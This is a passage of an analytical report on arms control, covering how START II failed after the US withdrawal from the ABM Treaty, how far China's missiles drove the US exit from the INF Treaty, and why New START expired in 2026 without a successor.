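Woolf and Goldman think the package might have passed in 1997 or 1998, when START II was still popular in the Senate. After that, intelligence estimates of a growing missile threat from North Korea, Iran and Iraq increased support for a national missile defence. So missiles not covered by the American–Russian treaties were already hurting START II's prospects before George W. Bush became president.

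Another way forward was for the Senate to approve the START II protocol alone and for the Duma then to relax Article 9. In June 2001 Woolf and Goldman thought Moscow might agree to this if the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty and accepted limits on its national defence. A "grand compromise" was also discussed, in which Russia would permit a limited defence in Alaska and the United States would accept a much lower offensive ceiling. Clinton's negotiators proposed 100 interceptors there, and Putin wanted a limit of 1,500 warheads or fewer. But American military leaders reportedly opposed going so low, Russia would not agree to the Alaskan site, and 25 Republican senators vowed to vote against any deal on ABM Treaty changes. In September 2000 Clinton left the decision on deployment to the next president.

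### Bush's decision to leave

George W. Bush wanted to replace the ABM Treaty rather than amend it. At his first meeting with Putin, in June 2001, Bush said the treaty "codifies hostility" and that the real danger was blackmail by rogue states. The White House's declassified *Restricted Meeting with Russian President Vladimir Putin* (2001) also records that Putin asked what the treaty prevented the United States from doing, and said that Washington was using North Korea's missile programme as an "excuse" to get out of it.

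That autumn the two governments came close to an agreement that would have allowed American tests while keeping the ABM Treaty in place. According to Woolf, Russia was reportedly willing to permit some tests if it could review and approve them first and the limits on deployment remained. The Bush administration was willing to keep Russia informed but not to give it a veto. On 8 November Bush gave Putin two options by telephone, according to a transcript from the National Security Archive (2001). If Russia accepted unrestricted American testing, the United States would share information and stay in the treaty "for a period of time". Otherwise it would give notice of withdrawal and begin testing six months later. Putin replied that he would think it over, according to Meduza's *We speak of our friendship* (2026).

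Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001. He said the treaty "hinders our government's ability to develop ways to protect our people" from missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Brief Chronology of START II*. The formal notice to Russia cited the spread of weapons of mass destruction and the development of long-range missiles by several states. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, later named North Korea and Iran as examples.

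If Bush's explanation was sincere, other countries' missiles were an indirect cause of START II's final collapse. They made the ABM Treaty's limit on interceptors too low for the United States, and the US withdrawal from that treaty then brought down START II because Russia had tied the two together. The missiles did not make START II's own ceiling too low for the United States, which never argued that it needed more than 3,500 warheads because of North Korea or Iran.

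Those missiles may not have forced the decision. The near-agreement on testing suggests that the United States could have continued its missile defence work for a time without leaving the treaty. Bush's officials also saw detailed arms control treaties in general as relics of the Cold War. But the stated reason was not just a pretext. The ABM Treaty banned nationwide defences, so even a modest system against North Korea would eventually have required Russia's consent or an American exit.

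### The events of June 2002

When the American withdrawal took effect, Bush promised to deploy a missile defence as soon as possible, and Wolfowitz announced that work was about to start on interceptor silos in Alaska.

On 14 June the Russian Foreign Ministry declared that the conditions for START II's entry into force no longer existed. Its statement, reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II* (2002), cited the US refusal to ratify START II and the 1997 agreements, and the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. The first complaint needs qualifying, because the Senate had approved the original START II in 1996, though it had never voted on the amended version that Russia ratified.

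Russia's declaration had little legal effect. The only START II obligation Russia had to renounce was a signatory's duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose while ratification was pending. Boese called the step "more symbolic than substantive".

### How much did the withdrawal cause?

The sequence of events counts against the simple claim that the US withdrawal killed START II. Article 9 had already held up the treaty for two years, and neither Clinton nor Bush had asked the Senate to approve what the article required. On 11 December 2001, two days before the American notice of withdrawal, the Russian defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, still said that Russia would not carry out START II until the United States ratified it.

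Bush and Putin had also moved on to lower limits than START II's. In November 2001 Bush announced that he would cut American forces to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads over ten years, with or without a treaty. He and Putin wrote that range into SORT on 24 May 2002, twenty days before the ABM Treaty ended. But Russia had known since December that the ABM Treaty was ending, so SORT's date does not show that START II failed independently of the withdrawal. Responding to the withdrawal notice, Putin said it was now particularly important to put the planned cuts into legal form. SORT may have been partly an attempt to limit the damage from the withdrawal.

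Putin's other reactions suggest that Russia did not see an immediate danger. In April 2000 he had warned the Duma that if the United States destroyed the ABM Treaty, Russia would leave START II and every other treaty limiting strategic and conventional weapons. When the United States gave notice of its withdrawal, he called it a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia's security, because Russia could already overcome missile defences. Russia stayed in START I and agreed in SORT to a limit of 2,200 warheads, below START II's 3,500. That would have been a strange choice if it had thought American defences were about to make 3,500 too few. START II's MIRV ban may partly explain why Russia left that treaty but accepted a lower limit in SORT. Under SORT, Russia could keep its multiple-warhead missiles, which gave it a cheaper way to maintain its force and to add warheads later if American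 defences grew.

The withdrawal did remove START II's last route into force. Without an ABM Treaty, the agreements on its membership and the defences it covered had no purpose, so the United States could not sensibly satisfy Article 9. Relaxing the article would have been hard to justify in Moscow, because the Duma had approved START II largely to preserve the ABM Treaty. On 19 December 2001, Ivanov said that START II would now never enter into force.

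The two governments blamed each other for START II's failure but described much the same dispute. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, blamed the unacceptable conditions Russia had attached, meaning its insistence on the ABM Treaty and the 1997 agreements. Moscow blamed Washington for rejecting those conditions. By 2000, disagreement over missile defence was the main obstacle on both sides. It had become decisive only because the cost of the MIRV ban, the Duma's feud with Yeltsin and the bombing of Iraq and Yugoslavia had already delayed the treaty for so many years.

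If the Duma had approved START II in 1996, the treaty could have entered into force before the Senate turned against the ABM Treaty. It is much less certain that START II would have survived the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002. START I survived it, but unlike START II, it did not require Russia to give up its MIRVed ICBMs.

### What SORT kept and what it dropped

The reductions largely survived START II's failure. SORT's upper limit of 2,200 warheads was 37 per cent below START II's 3,500, although different counting rules exaggerate the gap. The United States counted only "operationally deployed" warheads, which left out those assigned to submarines in overhaul. Under START's rules, the planned US force would have been closer to 2,500, according to Woolf. That is still well below START II's ceiling, and about what Clinton and Yeltsin had planned for START III.

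Washington also went ahead with many of the cuts that START II would have required. It planned to retire all 50 of its ten-warhead Peacekeeper missiles and take four Trident submarines out of nuclear service. These cuts would have left about 3,800 deployed warheads in 2007, somewhat more than START II would have allowed at the end of that year. Russia's forces were declining because of age and lack of money. Both countries therefore had reasons other than START II to reduce their arsenals.

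The MIRV ban disappeared. Russia could keep its SS-18s for longer or put several warheads on its newest ICBM, the Topol-M, if it modified the missile enough to count as a new type under START I. A State Department spokesman said Bush was "not terribly concerned" about how Russia deployed its warheads. A lower warhead total could not by itself ease the "use or lose" pressure that the ban was meant to reduce. Russia also later built weapons designed to evade missile defences.

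The loss of START II also weakened verification. The treaty would have added inspections to confirm that Russia had destroyed its heavy missiles and converted their silos, and to check how many weapons each bomber could carry. SORT had no inspections of its own and relied on those of START I, which were due to end in December 2009, three years before SORT's limit would apply.

Russian negotiators wanted counting and elimination rules that would make the cuts hard to reverse. The Americans wanted to keep some of the removed warheads in reserve, and SORT let them do so. The treaty also let either side withdraw on three months' notice without citing an extraordinary event.

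## How far did China's missiles drive the US out of the INF Treaty?

China's missiles made some American strategists want weapons that the INF Treaty banned, and Russia's violation gave the United States a reason for leaving that its allies could accept. If Russia had obeyed the treaty, the United States would probably still have been in it at the end of 2019, however many missiles China had. There is a stronger case that China's missiles led Washington to stop trying to repair the treaty.

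### What the treaty banned, and for whom

The treaty banned ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. Neither party could possess, produce or flight-test them, according to the text in the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987). The ban did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, or interceptors built solely to hit objects above the earth's surface.

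The American and Soviet governments were mainly concerned with Europe. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a three-warhead missile that could reach most NATO countries but not the United States. NATO responded in 1979 with a plan to deploy 572 American missiles in Western Europe while offering to negotiate, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* recounts. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles under the INF Treaty and the United States had destroyed 846.

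China was not a party to the INF Treaty, and over the next quarter of a century it built a large force of the missiles that the two parties had given up, most of them with conventional warheads. The treaty's ban covered conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones. This had mattered little in Europe, where the dispute was about nuclear missiles, but in Asia it kept the United States from answering China's force with land-based conventional missiles of its own.

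### Russia's complaint about other countries

Russia was the first of the two parties to object that other countries could build missiles the treaty barred it from having. In January 2005 its defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, reportedly asked his American counterpart, Donald Rumsfeld, how Washington would react if Russia left the treaty. Rumsfeld reportedly did not protest. *Russia Eyes Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty As Next Pullout* (Quamme, 2007) attributes this account to an unnamed source close to the Russian defence ministry.

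Putin made the complaint public in Munich two years later. In *Speech and the Following Discussion at the Munich Conference on Security Policy*, Putin (2007) listed North Korea, South Korea, India, Iran, Pakistan and Israel, but not China, as countries with such missiles, and said that only Russia and the United States had to do without them. Gottemoeller (2007) reports in *The INF Conundrum* that Ivanov included China a few days later. In private, Ivanov told Robert Gates, Rumsfeld's successor, that Russia wanted to leave the treaty to counter Iran, Pakistan and China.

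Russia also objected to US missile defence. The chief of the general staff, Yury Baluyevsky, said Russia would inevitably withdraw from the treaty if the United States went ahead with missile defence sites in Poland and the Czech Republic. Quamme doubted that this was the main motive, because Ivanov had raised the idea of leaving before the dispute over the sites began. Russia could also have threatened the ten interceptors planned for Poland with short-range missiles from Kaliningrad, which the treaty allowed. Gates said in April 2007 that he thought Russia was worried about threats to its south.

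Russia proposed extending the ban to all countries instead of withdrawing. On 12 October Putin told Gates and Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, that Russia would find it difficult to stay in the treaty unless it became universal, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Russia threatens to leave missile treaty* (2007). Washington agreed to a joint appeal, and the two delegations presented it at the United Nations on 25 October. The American delegate said that the number of missiles relevant to the treaty was growing every day, according to the United Nations' *Number of Missiles Relevant to Treaty Grows ‘Quantitatively and Qualitatively’ Each Day* (2007).

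No other country joined. The appeal, in the United Nations' *Joint United States-Russian Statement on the Treaty on the Elimination of Intermediate-Range* (2007), only called on "all interested countries" to discuss the possibility of giving up these missiles. It named no country, set no date for talks and did not suggest what a state might get in exchange for destroying its missiles. In 1987 each side had given up missiles that threatened the other's allies or territory. By 2007 the United States and Russia had no missiles of this class left to trade, at least officially, and the United States would have kept its sea- and air-launched missiles under a universal ban. China would have had to scrap most of its missile force for very little in return.

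Russia's sincerity is also in doubt. Daniel Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had probably begun secret work on a banned missile by the mid-2000s. If he was right, the work was under way when Russia called for everyone else to accept the ban.

### The 9M729

The missile was the 9M729, a Russian ground-launched cruise missile. The American case against it depended on two kinds of test. The treaty let a party test a sea- or air-launched missile from a fixed launcher on land, at any range. According to Coats, Russia tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, as if it were meant for ships or aircraft, and then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Each test looked permissible alone, but together they gave Russia a missile that could fly a banned distance from a mobile launcher.

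This may explain why the United States was slow to accuse Russia. The tests began in 2008, but Gottemoeller, by then the State Department official responsible for the dispute, testified that American analysts realised only later in the series that the missile was ground-launched. The Obama administration told Congress of its concerns in late 2011, raised them with Russia in May 2013 and publicly declared a violation in July 2014. Some in Congress suspected that the administration had also delayed to avoid endangering the Senate's approval of New START in 2010.

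Russia evidently deployed the missile in December 2016. General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed the deployment to Congress the following March and said it was meant to threaten NATO facilities. By the end of 2018, the United States counted several missile battalions.

Russia at first denied that the missile existed. After Washington published its designation, 9M729, in late 2017, Russia acknowledged the missile but said it had never flown a prohibited distance. Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, said a maximum-range test in September 2017 had covered less than 480 kilometres. In January 2019 Russia showed foreign military attachés the missile's canister and said the missile was longer than an older, permitted one only because it had a bigger warhead and guidance system. American and other NATO officials stayed away. Nobody could tell from the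 canister how far the missile could fly, and the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could cover before running out of fuel.

The evidence that Russia violated the treaty is much better than Russia's explanation. The United States never published the test data, so outsiders cannot check its finding. But it gave Russia the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved, and two administrations with very different views of arms control reached the same conclusion. NATO's defence ministers also called on Russia to return to compliance.

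Russia also accused the US of violating the treaty, citing American target missiles, armed drones and the missile defence site in Romania. The accusation about Romania was the most substantial because the site used a land-based version of the Mk-41, a launcher that can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships. The US replied that the version in Romania lacked the software and equipment to fire Tomahawks and that nobody had ever fired an offensive missile from it. The Congressional Research Service judged that the launcher did not meet the treaty's definition of a banned one, but acknowledged that Russia would be hard to convince because the treaty did not require the land and ship versions to look different.

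In Geneva on 15 January 2019, Russia reportedly offered to display the 9M729 if the United States would show that its launchers in Romania could not fire banned missiles. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and supporting equipment.

### China's missiles and what they were for

At a Senate hearing in April 2017, Senator Tom Cotton asked Admiral Harry Harris, the head of US Pacific Command, how many missiles he had in the banned range. "I have none, sir," Harris replied. He estimated that about 90 per cent of China's land-based missiles fell within that range, according to Fox News' *Adm. Harris*.

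A 2019 analysis by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, gave similar figures. It said China had more than 2,000 ballistic and cruise missiles, about 95 per cent of which would have violated the treaty if China had been a party (quoted in The National Interest's *China's Missiles Are a Dumb Reason for America to Quit the INF Treaty*). That is about 1,900 missiles, slightly more than the Soviet Union had to destroy. Few of these were nuclear weapons. The commission cited an estimate that China had about 120 land-based missiles able to carry nuclear warheads, most of them ICBMs, which the INF Treaty did not cover.

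In the commission's view, the force was meant to threaten American forces that might intervene in a regional war. *Leaving the INF Treaty Won't Help Trump Counter China* (Vaddi, 2019) describes a danger zone extending thousands of kilometres into the Pacific, in which China could strike the ships and aircraft that the United States would need to defend its allies. So the ceiling of zero hurt the United States because China gained an advantage in conventional war with a kind of weapon that the United States had renounced, not because China added to the nuclear weapons that the United States had to deter.

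Harris wanted to renegotiate the treaty to get relief from its limits, but he did not want to leave it. Sputnik (2017) quoted him as saying that, because the treaty limited nuclear weapons, he "would never advocate unilateral withdrawal." Air & Space Forces Magazine's *PACOM Boss Says INF Treaty Is Outdated* reports that he was also worried about Iran's missiles and about whether the treaty would stop the United States from building hypersonic weapons.

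Selva told Congress the same year that there were "no military requirements we cannot currently satisfy" because of the treaty. This is compatible with Harris's statement, since Harris had no land-based missiles in the banned range but the United States had thousands of Tomahawks and air-launched missiles that could hit the same targets. Selva did not claim that these missiles would always be enough.

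Advocates of land-based missiles argued that they would be cheaper than ships and bombers and harder for China to destroy. Vaddi doubted the savings. A Pershing II, the American ballistic missile that the treaty eliminated, would have cost about $10.7 million in 2019, compared with about $1.2 million for a Tomahawk. A destroyer that carries up to 90 Tomahawks could cost $1.8 billion, which makes launching from a truck look cheap, but the destroyer can also do many other things. Vaddi accepted that mobile missiles on land were harder to find. They would be difficult to base, however, because Guam is small and already an obvious target, and most of China is out of range from Australia.

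### How repair turned into withdrawal

In December 2017, after a year-long review, the Trump administration decided to keep the treaty and pressure Russia to comply. It planned sanctions on the companies that had made the 9M729 and began research on a conventional missile of its own, which the treaty allowed as long as the United States did not produce or test one. It promised to stop both if Russia complied. A senior State Department official called the treaty "a pillar of international security and stability". China's missiles were already known at the time, and the policy did not make keeping the treaty conditional on them.

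On 20 October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, citing Russia's violation and China's absence from the treaty. He said the United States would have to develop the kind of missiles it banned because both countries were doing so. John Bolton, national security adviser since April, took the message to Moscow, where he told reporters that the treaty was a Cold War agreement between two countries, but several countries now had these missiles. He pointed to China in particular.

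The official explanation then narrowed to Russia's breach of the treaty. In December Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply. When Trump confirmed the withdrawal on 1 February 2019, he said the reason was that Russia had fielded a prohibited missile that posed "a direct threat to our allies and troops abroad", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2019). The United States gave formal notice the next day.

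The United States could have cited China's missiles under the supreme-interests clause, as it had cited other countries' missiles when it left the ABM Treaty. But citing China alone would have made the United States responsible for ending a treaty that protected Europe. Blaming Russia was accurate and better diplomacy, so the wording of the notice is weak evidence of how much China mattered.

Analysts disagreed at the time about how much China's missiles mattered. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center think tank, wrote days after the announcement that the emphasis on China was new and that Moscow had previously complained about China more than Washington had. He attributed the decision to a distrust of treaties. In *Why China Is Worried About the End of the INF Treaty*, Zhao (2018) thought that Bolton's influence and Trump's impulsiveness contributed, but that widespread and long-standing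 American concern about China's missiles mattered more.

The record supports Zhao's view that the concern was an old one. Bolton called for withdrawal in 2014, and in April 2015 a witness told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that the treaty was a diplomatic barrier to the missiles the United States needed in Asia. Krepon was right that no president had used this argument before. But strategists had made it for years, and Bolton, who was one of the people making it, was running the National Security Council in 2018.

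### Would the US have left a treaty that Russia obeyed?

China's missiles alone probably would not have driven the US out of the treaty, at least in 2019. China's build-up began in the mid-1990s, and for two decades no administration tried to leave because of it. Even Harris, whose command had the most to gain from withdrawal, opposed it. Congress was pressing for a new American missile by 2017, but it passed those measures in response to Russia's violation. Japan's prime minister called the withdrawal undesirable even though Russia had broken the treaty and China's missiles could reach Japan. European allies would have been much harder to persuade if Russia had been complying.

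The main counter-evidence is the ABM Treaty, which the United States left without accusing Russia of a breach. But that treaty banned the defence Washington wanted, whereas the INF Treaty left the United States free to aim any number of sea- and air-launched missiles at China. If Russia had been complying with the INF Treaty, it might also have agreed to change it, because it had wanted relief from the treaty itself since 2005. An amendment allowing conventional ground-launched missiles in Asia would have been worth exploring.

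### Would it have stayed in a broken treaty if China had no such missiles?

It is hard to tell how far China's missiles drove the decision. The United States stayed in the treaty for more than four years after publicly accusing Russia of a violation, including nearly two years after Russia deployed the missile, so it could evidently tolerate a violation for some time. Withdrawal also had an obvious drawback as a punishment. Stephen Rademaker, a former official in the George W. Bush administration, told Congress in 2014 that Russia wanted to be rid of the treaty and that the United States should not do it the favour.

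That argument would have been stronger without China. The United States had little use for new land-based missiles in Europe. Hosting them had divided NATO in the 1980s, and in 2019 the alliance said it had no intention of deploying nuclear ones there. Leaving the treaty would have let Russia deploy as many missiles as it liked while giving the United States little it wanted. China's missiles changed that calculation by giving the United States a use for the weapons the treaty banned.

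Even without China's missiles, the treaty might not have lasted much longer. Jim Mattis, the defence secretary, said in 2017 that Russia's violation gave it no significant military advantage, but by October 2018 he called the situation "untenable". Russia showed no sign of destroying the 9M729. A different administration might have suspended its own obligations, or stayed in and built more sea-launched missiles, but it would have been keeping a ban that Russia was breaking. China probably affected when and how the United States left more than whether it left.

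Both pressures had existed since at least 2014, so they do not explain why the policy changed within ten months of the December 2017 decision. The most obvious change in those months was Bolton's appointment.

Other countries' missiles may also have contributed indirectly to the US withdrawal, through their effect on Russia. If Ivanov meant what he told Gates, Russia developed banned missiles partly in response to its neighbours' missiles, including China's. But the 9M729's deployment against NATO suggests that this was at most part of the motive. Russia could also have withdrawn openly, but violating the treaty in secret let it develop the missile while the United States remained bound.

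### Where the new missiles went

If China was an important motive, we would expect the United States to have sent its new missiles to Asia. Mark Esper, who had just become defence secretary, said the day after the treaty ended that he wanted to place missiles there, preferably within months. The United States could not do so at first. The Pentagon said in August 2019 that its work on mobile, conventional missiles was at an early stage because the United States had obeyed the treaty. That month it tested a ground-launched cruise missile using an Mk-41 launcher. The test did not prove that the Romanian site could launch such a missile, but it made Russia's complaint about the launcher more plausible.

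In April 2024, almost five years after the United States left the treaty, the US Army sent its Typhon launcher, which fires Tomahawks and the shorter-range SM-6, to the northern Philippines for an exercise and then left it there. It took a Typhon to Australia for a test firing in July 2025 and to Japan for an exercise that September. In July 2024, three months after the Philippine deployment, the American and German governments announced that the United States would begin periodic deployments of Tomahawks, SM-6s and hypersonic missiles to Germany in 2026.

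The order of the deployments fits the China motive, since the first overseas deployment of a missile that the treaty would have banned went to a place within reach of China. That deployment also shows that Vaddi was too pessimistic about Asian allies, at least about the Philippines, whose new president was much more willing to confront Beijing. But a Typhon battery has only 16 missiles ready to fire, four on each of its four launchers, while the commission estimated that China had about 1,900. A single US destroyer could have brought far more Tomahawks to the region. These deployments are also weak evidence of what Trump and Bolton intended in 2018, because a different president made the 2024 decisions, after Russia had invaded Ukraine and relations with China had worsened further.

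After the treaty ended, Putin promised not to deploy land-based missiles of the banned ranges in any region unless American ones appeared there first. NATO rejected the offer because Russia's 9M729 was already in service. Russia ended this voluntary restraint on 4 August 2025, and its foreign ministry cited American missile deployments in Europe and Asia, including the Typhon in the Philippines. doc.surf's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* gives that date as Russia's withdrawal from the treaty, but the treaty had lapsed six years earlier. The promise already meant little by then, because in November 2024 Russia had fired the Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

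## Why did New START expire without a successor, and how much was China the reason?

New START could not be extended again after 2021, and by February 2026 the United States and Russia had not negotiated a replacement. The Trump administration's main argument for letting the limits expire was China's growing arsenal. That concern was real, but it does not explain why fifteen years had passed without a successor, and the United States could still have accepted Russia's offer to keep the limits informally for another year.

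### The 2020 attempt to bring China in

American governments wanted a broader treaty almost from the start. After New START took effect in 2011, the Obama administration proposed talks on all American and Russian warheads, including shorter-range ones and those in storage. Russia refused, according to CISAC.

The first Trump administration turned to the subject seriously only in its last year. In May 2020 its negotiator, Marshall Billingslea, insisted that China take part. At a meeting with Russian officials in Vienna that June, he put Chinese flags on a table in front of empty seats. China called the gesture "unserious, unprofessional, and unappealing". In *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*, Daryl Kimball (2026), executive director of the Arms Control Association, recounts that China's leaders urged the United States and Russia to reduce their own arsenals further,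 and that Russia responded by saying Britain and France would also have to join.

Billingslea also proposed a one-year freeze on all American and Russian warheads, with monitoring that the two sides would still have to negotiate. Moscow accepted the freeze but rejected the monitoring. CISAC doubts the idea was practical, because setting up the monitoring could have taken as long as the freeze. Trump left office in January 2021 without an agreement with either country.

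### Extension, war and suspension

Within weeks of taking office, Joe Biden agreed with Vladimir Putin to extend New START for five years without including China. Their governments then held three meetings on "strategic stability". The United States broke off these talks after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

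Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, though Russia said it would stay within the numerical limits. Both governments stopped exchanging public data on their deployed warheads and launchers that year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Status of World Nuclear Forces*. Thomas Wright, who worked on Biden's National Security Council, called what remained a "zombie extension" and noted that Russia had linked arms control to the war in Ukraine, according to RFE/RL's *Washington Seeks New Path On Nuclear Arms As Treaty With Russia Expires* (2026).

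The war therefore did much of the damage to the prospects for a successor before China's arsenal became the main American argument. A successor would have taken time even in better conditions. Mike Albertson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory points out in *Taking a Deep Breath after the New START Treaty Expires* (2026) that New START took almost a year to negotiate, although both sides wanted a deal and had START I to work from. He adds that they failed to agree on a successor during either the treaty's first ten years or its five-year extension.

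### Putin's offer and the last days of the treaty

On 22 September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries keep to New START's main limits for one year after it expired. He did not offer to restore inspections or the treaty's other verification measures. Trump said the proposal sounded like a "good idea", but his government never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026).

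On 4 February 2026, the day before the treaty expired, Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said it was "impossible to do something that doesn't include China". A month earlier, Trump had told *The New York Times* that China ought to be part of a new treaty, but added, "I would do a deal with Russia without the Chinese."

Axios reported on 5 February that American and Russian officials in Abu Dhabi had discussed observing the limits informally for six months while negotiations resumed. The Kremlin's spokesman confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not. Trump posted the same day that experts should instead work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said of the reported understanding, "I know of no such agreement", but added that the matter was still for the president to decide, according to the Arms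 Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026).

Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. He thought Washington was in no hurry to exceed them. The legal limits had expired, but there was no immediate rush to deploy more warheads.

### How large are the three arsenals?

The table lists each country's total stockpile, including warheads in storage, separately from the deployed strategic warheads that New START limited. The figures are estimates from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

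| Country | Stockpile, January 2025 | Stockpile, January 2026 | Deployed strategic warheads, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 | About 1,670 |
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 | About 1,796 |
| China | 600 | 620 | Perhaps 34 |

Most of Russia's apparent increase comes from a reassessment of its shorter-range weapons. China's deployed figure is very uncertain because it rests partly on private remarks by American officials about Chinese submarine patrols. Kristensen and Korda think China still keeps the vast majority of its warheads in storage. In July, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) put the Chinese total slightly lower, at about 600.

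The deployed figures also include several hundred weapons kept at bomber bases, whereas New START counted each deployed bomber as one warhead. By that rule, the United States had roughly 1,430 deployed warheads and Russia had roughly 1,650, against a limit of 1,550. The Russian estimate is too rough to show that Russia broke its promise, and the data exchanges and inspections that might have settled the question had stopped.

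According to Zhang (2026), in *China’s Nuclear Buildup*, China had about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. Since 2020 it has built some 320 silos for ICBMs in three desert fields. The Pentagon called China's recent military buildup "historic" in its latest annual report on the country's military, from December 2025, according to Noury (2025), in *China’s military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*. It still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

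To reach 1,000 warheads by the end of 2030, China would have to add about 76 a year. SIPRI's estimates show it adding only about 20 in 2025, and it has averaged fewer than 50 a year since 2019. It has plenty of room for more, as the Pentagon thinks it has loaded only a little over 100 missiles into its three new silo fields. But even 1,000 warheads would be only about a quarter of either the American or the Russian stockpile, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

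### The American case for a different treaty

Rubio made the administration's argument most fully in *The Next Era of Nuclear Arms Control*, an essay published the day after New START expired. He wrote that China's "rapid and opaque expansion" had made treaties between only the United States and Russia "obsolete", because the United States could soon face "not one, but two, nuclear peers". By his figures, China's arsenal had nearly tripled, from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads. Zhang gives a higher figure of 290 for 2019, and Zhang's numbers show the arsenal a little more than doubling, which is still a large increase in so short a time.

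Rubio also blamed Russia. He wrote that it had stopped implementing the treaty in 2023 after "flouting its terms for years", which left the United States to choose between binding itself alone and finding a new approach. His account leaves out Putin's offer, under which both countries would have kept the limits. But Rubio had a point about enforcement, because without inspections the United States would have had to rely on satellites and other intelligence to tell whether Russia was keeping to the limits.

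Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, made a similar case in Geneva the same day, calling a treaty with just one nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026 and going forward". Besides China, he cited "serial Russian violations", the growth of stockpiles worldwide and flaws in New START itself, according to AFP's *US urges new three-way nuclear deal with Russia and China* (2026).

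DiNanno's main objection to New START was that it left out Russia's tactical (shorter-range) weapons. He called it an "intolerable disadvantage" that the treaty covered almost all deployed US nuclear weapons but only a fraction of Russia's much larger stockpile. He also complained about new Russian systems outside the treaty. The Washington Times (2026) names two: Skyfall, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and Poseidon, an underwater drone with a nuclear warhead.

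The imbalance in tactical weapons is large, but it already existed when the United States signed New START in 2010. In March 2026 the State Department said there were no signs yet of a large-scale Russian increase, according to Kristensen and Korda. The new systems are a more recent problem, though not yet a big one. Russia says Skyfall flew 14,000 kilometres in an October 2025 test, but it is probably several years from being operational.

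These complaints would have made it difficult to replace New START with a similar treaty even if China had no nuclear weapons. For years Russia had refused to negotiate on tactical nuclear weapons because it sees them as compensating for American and NATO advantages in conventional forces. According to CISAC, the United States would probably have to discuss its long-range conventional weapons to change Russia's mind, and the Pentagon would find that hard to accept.

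### China's refusal

Liang reports that China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, answered DiNanno the same day, saying that "China will not take part in nuclear disarmament negotiations at this stage". Shen said that the United States and Russia had "special and primary responsibilities" to cut first, and urged Washington to respond positively to Putin's offer. So China wanted the ceiling on the United States and Russia to continue while it remained free to build.

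Beijing had given the same answer in August 2025, when it refused to join three-way talks because the American and Russian arsenals were far larger than its own, according to Kommersant's *Трамп* (2026). The American stockpile is in fact about six times the size of China's, and the Russian one about seven times. A government with 620 warheads also has little reason to accept limits while two rivals with thousands each keep their deployed forces at current levels.

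The reply is less convincing as a reason to refuse all talks. China has not said how large its arsenal will become, so other governments have to guess when they plan. It says it keeps its forces at the minimum that national security requires, which could mean almost any number. Kimball, who blames Washington for the loss of the New START limits, also thinks China should do more. He points out that China, like the other four nuclear powers in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, has a legal duty to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race.

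China has at times been willing to talk with the United States alone. Senior officials from the two countries discussed nuclear weapons in Washington in November 2023, but China did not continue the talks, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. Kimball therefore wanted Trump to propose two-way talks with China instead of three-way ones.

Based on his reading of Chinese sources, Zhang thinks China is expanding its nuclear arsenal mainly because its leaders fear that American strikes and missile defences could leave it unable to retaliate. He does not think China wants, or could achieve, parity with the United States. If he is right, an invitation to join a treaty would not address the fear behind the buildup.

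Albertson argues that even if China accepted a treaty with equal limits, it could build up to the American level, and the United States would still face two equals. A treaty that held China's arsenal at its current size would be far more useful to Washington, but he considers it wholly unrealistic given what China would want in return. Because China is still modernising its forces and has little incentive to negotiate, he concludes that requiring its participation probably means "the effort is dead at the start".

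### Was giving up the limits a choice?

In his statement of 4 February, Kimball wrote that nothing prevented the United States and Russia from keeping New START's main limits while they negotiated a new framework. He accused the administration of holding an agreement with Russia "hostage" to a three-way deal, as it had in 2020, without explaining how it would get China to take part. Thomas Countryman, the Arms Control Association's chairman, warned that insisting on three-way talks could become an excuse for doing nothing.

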